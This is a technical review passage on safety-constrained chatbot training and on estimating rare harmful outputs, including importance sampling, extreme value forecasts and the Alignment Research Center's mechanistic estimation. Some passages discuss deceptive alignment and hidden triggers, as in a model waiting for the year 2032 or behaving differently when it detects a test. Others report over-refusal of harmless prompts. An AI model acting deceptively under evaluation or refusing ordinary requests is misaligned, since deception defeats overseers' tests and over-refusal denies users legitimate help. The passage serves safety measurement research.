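Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), averages $\max(C, 0)$ instead of the cost $C$, so in this example the penalty keeps growing. In each training batch, RePO separates safe answers from unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, so making them still safer earns nothing. For the unsafe ones it maximizes

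$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda},$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and the division keeps the two groups on a similar scale. After each batch, the weight $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average of $\max(C,0)$.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ never falls. The usual Lagrangian argument requires some policy to be strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero, and an average of $\max(C,0)$ can't be negative, so no such policy exists. Peng and colleagues instead prove that an unlimited penalty is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. But they cap $\lambda$ at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, so the proof doesn't cover the models they trained.

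The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, they also included SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, again with a limit on expected cost. The scores come from learned reward and cost models.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
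| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca, Safe RLHF's average was far below the limit, yet about one answer in 11 was unsafe. RePO's average was only slightly lower, but it had fewer than half as many unsafe answers. On Llama, nearly one in four of Safe RLHF's answers was unsafe, compared with about one in 12 for RePO. (SACPO missed the average limit on Llama, so its result there is another case of failed optimization.)

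The comparison with Safe RLHF does not isolate the effect of the new penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. They downloaded the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca rather than training it alongside RePO. They trained both versions of Llama, but with different learning rates, and RePO's average cost was also much lower. A lower limit for Safe RLHF might have closed some of the gap, but they kept the limit at 0.

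Their training records are better evidence. They trained Alpaca five times with each method on each of three sets of prompts. On one set, the starting model already met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did little to reduce that share, and by the end the model still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the 128 prompts in a batch, compared with only a few after training with RePO. Safe RLHF stopped correcting the unsafe answers because the optimization had succeeded in meeting the developer's limit on the average.

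The RAD experiments of Chittepu and colleagues support the same conclusion. The version that counted only the worst answers gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher.

This is a strong argument against averaging a cost that lets safe answers offset unsafe ones, but not against averages in general, since RePO also uses one. RePO's results don't show whether training on a true maximum over answers would work. They also measure how many answers are unsafe, not how unsafe the worst ones are. The worst answers from a model with 4% unsafe answers could be more unsafe than those from a model with 9%.

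Some unsafe answers may also persist because training provides no way to improve on them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the sampled answers to a difficult harmful prompt are equally unsafe, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from them. Replacing the average constraint with a tail limit wouldn't help with that prompt unless the sampling or scoring also changed.

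### What strictness costs a chatbot

A chatbot can easily be safe by refusing, and refusing a harmful request loses nothing the developer wants to keep. But training against harmful answers can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* calls the resulting loss a "safety tax". Peng and colleagues' additional test prompts were mostly harmful or controversial, so they don't show how large this loss is with RePO.

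Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, did measure it, for a different method that also aims to make every answer safe. SafeDPO builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Before training, SafeDPO swaps the two answers in any pair where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and discards any pair where both are unsafe. An optional margin then pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart.

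In theory, the best policy under this objective never gives an unsafe answer. The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the starting model has some minimum chance of giving a safe answer, which is reasonable since a refusal counts as safe. In practice, the trained model fell short, with about 97% of its answers safe according to the cost model.

Kim and colleagues then used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

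| Training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Safe RLHF gave 31 harmful answers and wholly or partly refused 8 harmless questions. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused 31 harmless questions. By the $3/p$ rule, 200 trials without a failure support only the claim that fewer than about 1.5% of answers to such prompts are harmful.

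Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many prompts are harmful and how serious the harm is. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts like those in XSTest. If half are harmful, SafeDPO prevents about 775 harmful answers and refuses about 460 more harmless questions than Safe RLHF does. If only 1% are harmful, it prevents about 15 harmful answers and refuses about 910 more harmless questions, which is roughly 60 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That could be worthwhile to prevent instructions for making a nerve agent, but hardly to prevent a rude joke. Most ordinary questions resemble harmful ones less closely than XSTest's do, so there should be fewer of these refusals in real use.

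On less difficult prompts, the stricter method made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues trained both models on the same data set, and five people rated two answers from each model to 100 questions from it. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.932, a gap equivalent to about two answers in 200. Helpfulness was also nearly equal, at 0.499 and 0.497. Before safety training, the model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Most of the loss in helpfulness on these questions therefore came with safety training of either kind, not with the move from an average to a limit on every answer.

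*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives a reason why strict constraints might reduce performance less for chatbots than for robots. In tasks such as navigation, moving faster earns reward but also causes collisions, whereas a chatbot's helpful answers also tend to be harmless. A chatbot trained for helpfulness alone produced the more harmless answer in 60.7% of comparisons with its starting model. But Kim and colleagues' model trained only on helpfulness preferences gave safe answers to 14.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness may go together on many questions, but they conflict when users ask for harmful help, and safety constraints are meant for those requests.

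A tail-weighted objective can also make a model less useful without making it much safer. One of Chittepu and colleagues' versions of RAD gave answers weights that rose linearly from the lowest-cost to the highest-cost. The reward model rated it less helpful than Safe RLHF, the share of safe answers rose only from 93% to 94%, and the weighted cost it was supposed to lower barely changed.

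## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

SafeDPO's perfect score on XSTest came from 200 answers, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000. By the $3/p$ rule, rarer failures need proportionally longer tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure's probability from far fewer trials than it would take to see one. Some of these methods now work on real chatbots for moderately rare failures, while others can estimate much rarer failures but only in very small networks.

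### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Because chatbots sample their answers, one refusal doesn't show that a request is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety test, without any added tricks to bypass their safeguards.

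For each request, they first collected the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random. Another model graded every answer between 0 and 1, and answers graded 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
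| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts every request that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it isn't a failure rate. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of being counted. The column is also sensitive to very rare mistakes by the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of perfectly safe requests.

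Still, the results show that a single answer to each request reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied with one answer per request but were ten percentage points apart with 10,000. This gap matters because someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one and can keep asking.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests requires generating and grading more than 3 million answers per model. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

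Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $y$ to a fixed request, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the less safe model gives it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is then

$$\sum_y p(y)\,h(y) \;=\; \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are answers drawn from the less safe model. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much likelier the tested model is to give it than the less safe model. The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

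Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The tested model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the less safe model with probability 0.2, so its weight is $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. Among 500 answers from the less safe model, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001.$$

The estimate's typical error is about 9% of the true value. If the developer had instead drawn 500 answers from the tested model, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to reach the same 9% error.

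Real savings are smaller because there are many possible harmful answers and their weights differ. Suppose there are two, A and B, and the tested model gives each with probability 0.00005. The less safe model gives A with probability 0.2 but B with probability only 0.0001. About 95% of samples of 500 answers won't include B, and the estimate from these will be around half the true value. In the other 5%, B appears with a weight of 0.5 and the estimate is about ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a developer who makes only one will probably underestimate the risk.

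The less safe model therefore has to fail often but otherwise stay close to the tested one. Angell and colleagues made theirs by altering the tested model's internal calculations so that it refused less often. They chose the strength of the alteration automatically, using a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers drawn directly from the tested model. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

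They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts in reply to innocent questions, using 20 questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

These comparisons can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, because the direct samples were too small. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a direct sample of 10,000 answers contains only about ten harmful ones, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the direct sample contained no harmful answer. Their method also produced much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but the experiment doesn't show whether those are accurate.

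The method needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't apply it to a chatbot available only through a website. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and whole conversations, but haven't tried these extensions.

### How much the wording matters

An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to another request that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

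For example, Phi-4's estimated probability of answering a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording with the highest estimate out of 25. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, since some estimates will be too high by chance. But when the researchers sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts.

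A developer therefore needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across queries. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ independent queries, the probability that at least one of them exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 99.9% of queries have an elicitation probability below 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 queries will exceed 10%. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used it to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of most of the original requests.

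The formula fails when no test query exceeds $\tau$, because the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is then 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries users will send. To get a better estimate, a developer has to extrapolate beyond the worst query in the test.

### Forecasting the worst query from milder ones

Jones and colleagues extrapolate using extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values came from. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution.

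They first convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i).$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of $-2.6$, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.4. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores never gives a probability above 100%.

If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies

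$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores, where $a$ is negative. The researchers plot the ten highest scores from the test against the logarithms of the corresponding shares, and fit a straight line by least squares. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Converting $\psi_n$ back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

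The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst has $10^{-4}$, so the factor is 4/6. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, far above the 0.01% of the worst tested query.

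The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst tested query had a probability of $10^{-5}$ instead, the factor would be 5/6 and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about a fiftieth of the original forecast. Fitting the line to ten points makes each one matter less, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the results still vary with the choice of test queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

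Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the chatbot would give one particular sentence of instructions. This probability is quick to compute, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words.

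The study used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but if that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

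The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they would falsely reassure a developer who relied on them. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, instead of only the highest ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Scores on ordinary queries evidently help little in predicting the worst ones.

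The gap between the methods was larger in forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeded a set threshold. The researchers made these forecasts for shares so small that the test was unlikely to include such a query. With 1,000 test queries, the tail method was off by 0.76 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about six. The method that fitted all the scores was off by a factor of about 10,000.

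A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They made forecasts only for substances where none of 100 test queries had a 50% or higher chance of eliciting the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some later query would exceed 50%.

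In all these tests, the later queries came from the same distribution as the test queries, which isn't true when users change what they ask. The later sets were also at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries.

A more basic limitation is that extrapolation works only if the worst queries are more extreme versions of queries in the test. If a model has a hidden trigger, like the one Hubinger and colleagues studied, queries containing the trigger may fail every time while the others show no sign of it. A line fitted to queries without the trigger could accurately forecast the model's ordinary failures and still miss this one.

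### Estimating risk from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to detect failures of this kind without finding an input that triggers them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who don't think of that date could run any number of trials without seeing a failure.

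The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the plan. Let $M(x)$ be a model's output for input $x$, and let $C$ be a detector that returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

for a distribution $D$ broad enough to include some dangerous inputs. $D$ could be the procedure that a team of testers uses to invent attacks. Even if the team has never succeeded, its procedure may have a small chance of success, and that chance is what the researchers want to calculate.

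They are especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful goals behaves well while it believes it is being tested. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it is in a test, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A harmless model would be far less likely to do something catastrophic by accident, because catastrophic actions are usually complicated. Even a very imprecise estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two. The estimate would fail, though, if the model were waiting for an input that $D$ doesn't include, or if the detector couldn't recognize the harmful action.

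The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how a network's structure can help with estimation. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and examining the network establishes that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ trials, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

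As with layers of safeguards, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same inputs satisfied all three, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The Center hopes an algorithm can find such dependences in the network itself, using explanations that may be too large and complicated for a person to follow.

### Following a bell curve through the layers

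The simplest method in the Center's plan treats the model and the detector as one long network and tracks an approximate distribution through it. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the inputs with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. At a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. This step is exact.
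3. At a nonlinear layer such as ReLU, calculate the mean and covariance of the output, and continue with the Gaussian that has that mean and covariance. This step is an approximation, because the true distribution is no longer Gaussian.
4. At the last layer, read off the probability that the detector's output counts as a catastrophe.

A single ReLU shows how a Gaussian approximation can underestimate rare events. If the ReLU's input has a standard normal distribution, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and the method gets both right. The output exceeds 3 whenever the input does, about once in 740 cases. But a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 only about once in 240,000 cases, so the approximation underestimates the probability by a factor of more than 300. The problem is less severe when the next layer adds up many such outputs, because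 sums of many weakly related quantities tend to be close to Gaussian.

The Center said in 2024 that its methods hadn't yet outperformed importance sampling. It also identified two flaws in any method that works one layer at a time.

One problem is that the method doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second calculates the same property again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that doesn't track the calculation treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

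The other flaw concerns internal values that no real input could produce. If the approximate distribution includes such values, the estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own work, because the checks will seem to fail when they never would on real inputs. If the distribution excludes them, it corresponds to some set of real inputs and can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if that set contains a catastrophic input. The method then has to find such an input after all.

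### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods that search for failing inputs with methods that use the model's internal structure. It tests them on language models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The model "failed" when it predicted one particular token as the next, which is harmless.

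The researchers chose tokens that the models predicted with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, they changed the distribution of inputs, making tokens that favour the target output more common. The other two used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned $n$ runs into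 $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 runs became about 4.3 billion.

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD. The simple bell curve did hardly better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD for two reasons. First, minimizing an importance-sampling estimate in training amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Second, searching for failing inputs is sometimes infeasible. For example, the standard function SHA-256 scrambles any input into one of $2^{256}$ possible outputs. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate that output's probability as $2^{-256}$ by treating the function as random.

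### Results since 2024

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and inputs but was less favourable to importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros, but Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities.

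Their own method breaks a rare event into steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. It can make small changes because activations are numbers, whereas text changes only in whole tokens. But some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

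Whether this method beat QLD depended on how much the scoring penalized underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer QLD, despite its false alarms.

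Wu and Hilton's methods had already beaten direct sampling, but they still ran the model on thousands of inputs. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported a method that beat direct sampling without running the network at all, though only for untrained networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Their method extends the bell-curve approach by also tracking some of the ways the true distribution differs from a Gaussian.

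The researchers tested a new method for estimating the probability of rare events on a network with four hidden layers of 256 units. They estimated how often a value inside the network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, direct sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700. The new method had an error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative tested until probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

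The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling to estimate average outputs, and with four they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its unoptimized programs often take longer to run than sampling.

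Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that random weights don't have. A few complicated relationships between units may determine the behaviour of the whole network, and a method designed for random weights doesn't track them. The Center hopes to build a description of this structure during training, updating it at each step, but hasn't shown how. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, its partner in the contest, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

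### How rare a failure each method can reach

The table compares the rarest failures for which researchers have checked each method's estimates against direct sampling.

| Method | Tested on | Rarest failure checked | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | small open chatbots | about 1 in 10,000 answers to one request | 500–1,000 answers per request |
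| Extreme value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Claude models from 2024 | the worst of 90,000 queries | 100–1,000 queries |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | language models with 1–4 layers | 1 in a billion inputs, but often estimated as zero | 65,536 runs |
| Splitting into steps (Parulekar and Liu) | the same models | 1 in a billion inputs, with large errors for some tokens | stored activations, with many steps for each token |
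| Tracking distributions through layers (Wu and colleagues) | random, untrained networks | about 1 in 570,000 inputs, to within 30% | computation equal to 5,695 runs |

The probabilities in the table measure different things. Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and ask how often random answers are harmful. Wu and Hilton let the input vary and use a model that always gives the same output for a given input. Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query in a large set.

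The methods that reached one in a billion did so only on tiny models, partly because larger models take too much compute to check. Even in 4.3 billion runs, an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times, so the measured rate used as the true value has a typical error of nearly 50%. For a large chatbot, a direct check would require billions of full answers and a grader that almost never makes mistakes. Without such a check, a developer who estimates a risk of one in a billion has to defend the method's assumptions, much as the engineers Littlewood and Strigini describe have to defend claims that no test can confirm.

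Importance sampling and extreme value forecasts are the closest to practical use, and they can be combined. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues have since provided a method. A developer could now estimate the probability of any harmful answer to each of 1,000 queries, instead of the probability of one fixed sentence, and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. But a forecast for a billion queries would require extrapolating by a factor of a million, and Jones and colleagues tested their method only up to a factor of about a thousand.

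## Does a measured failure rate hold when the inputs change?

All the estimates in the last section assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in the test. This assumption may fail for four main reasons. A system may get new users or a new setting, as when the operator of the delivery vans expands from a dry city to a snowy one. People may search for inputs that make the system fail. The system may change its surroundings, for example if other drivers learn that the vans always give way and start cutting in front of them. Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, even if the requests are the same as in real use.

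### How much damage a small shift can do

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the test and $Q$ the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \,\big|P(A) - Q(A)\big|.$$

The inputs on which a model fails are one such set, so the failure rate in use is at most the measured rate plus the distance. If the distance is 0.01, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 can become

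$$0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101,$$

or about 1 in 100. This happens if 1% of queries in use are of a new kind on which the model always fails. The same shift could raise a failure rate of 10% only to 11%. A shift too small to matter for common failures can therefore make rare ones a hundred times as frequent.

The bound extends to quantities such as seconds of speeding per trip. If the quantity is always between 0 and $B$, the shift can raise its average by at most $B$ times the distance. For a van whose trips last up to 1,000 seconds, a distance of 0.01 could raise the average from 10 seconds of speeding to 20.

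A developer can often get a tighter bound by limiting how much more common any input becomes. The likelihood ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ measures this for each input, and the average cost in use is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,C].$$

If the constrained quantity is never negative and no input becomes more than $w$ times as likely, the quantity's average grows by at most a factor of $w$. If $w = 5$, for example, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 2,000. But if 1 query in 10,000 makes a model fail, an attacker who sends only those queries makes them 10,000 times as likely, and the model fails every time. Defences against attackers therefore need worst-case arguments.

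### Correcting a test for new inputs

The operator can also use the likelihood ratio to correct an old test without running new trips. Suppose 90% of a van's test trips were on dry roads, with an average of 5 seconds of speeding, and 10% were on wet roads, with an average of 20 seconds. The overall average was 6.5 seconds. If half of all trips in use are on wet roads, each dry test trip should count 5/9 as much as before and each wet one five times as much, which gives a corrected average of 12.5 seconds.

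*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) applies this idea to the ranges that conformal methods produce, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ordinary method sets the width of these ranges from its errors on past patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains why this fails when the mix of patients changes. If a group with small errors is over-represented among the past patients, the ranges are too narrow for everyone else.

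The weighted method weights each past patient's error in proportion to $w(x)$. The new patient's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and weights it the same way. It then finds the smallest error such that errors no larger than it hold at least 95% of the total weight. If the new patient alone has more than 5% of the weight, the range is infinite. An infinite range is useless to the doctor, but it shows that the data contain too few similar patients.

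This correction assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so that the drug has the same effect on similar patients in both hospitals. It also assumes that the developer knows the likelihood ratio. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that developers can estimate the ratio from data, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate.

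Reweighting also makes a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For 1,000 van trips with the weights above, this is 360. Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over possible calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) examines what a guarantee for one particular sample requires. In the paper's example, one group of inputs becomes 21 times as likely and the rest become slightly less likely. Simple bounds based on the largest ratio effectively divide the sample size by 21, although the rule of thumb reduces it by only about 17%.

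Standard reweighting also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the data used to build the system. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes the case where it does, called feedback covariate shift. For instance, a route planner trained on past trips may send vans to roads that looked safe only because few bad trips happened to be recorded there. Guarantees exist for one step of such feedback, but the weights must account for how the system's choices depend on its data.

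### Preparing for the worst reweighting

A developer who doesn't know the new distribution can prepare for a whole set of them. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the limit on the average with

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[C] \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of distributions that the developer considers possible.

One natural choice for $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in the test. The worst average over this set is exactly the CVaR:

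$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_w \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[wC] \;:\; 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1\Big\}.$$

The weighted average is highest when the cases with the highest costs get as much weight as allowed. Each case can have a weight of at most $1/\alpha$, and the weights must average 1, so giving the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases the maximum weight leaves none for the rest. The worst average is therefore the average cost of that fraction. For the van whose ten bad trips in 100 each have a cost of 100, an $\alpha$ of 10% gives each bad trip a weight of 10 and the others zero, so the worst average is 100.

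This is a reason to limit the tail even if one cares only about the average. If the worst 10% of trips average at most 25 seconds of speeding, the overall average will stay at or below 25 seconds in any new setting where no kind of trip becomes more than ten times as common. It also helps a developer choose what fraction of trips to count as the tail, since judging how far the inputs could change may be easier than judging how much of the tail matters.

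The worst reweighting for the van is pessimistic because it assumes that every trip is a bad one, which is unlikely in any real city. An operator who thinks only the weather will change can let the shares of wet and dry trips vary and keep everything else fixed. If the averages for the two kinds of trip are 5 and 20 seconds, the overall average stays within a limit of 25 seconds for any mix.

In tasks with many steps, the way the world responds to an action may also change. A robust constrained Markov decision process allows for this by replacing each estimated transition probability with a range and requiring the expected cost to stay within the limit for every value in that range. In Tangri and Calliess's grid world, crossing six tiles of ice costs 9 on average when the chance of slipping on each tile is 10%, and crossing six tiles of snow always costs 12. A limit of 12 on the average cost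 allows either route. But if the chance of slipping could be as high as 20%, the ice could cost 15 on average, so a robust policy has to take the snow.

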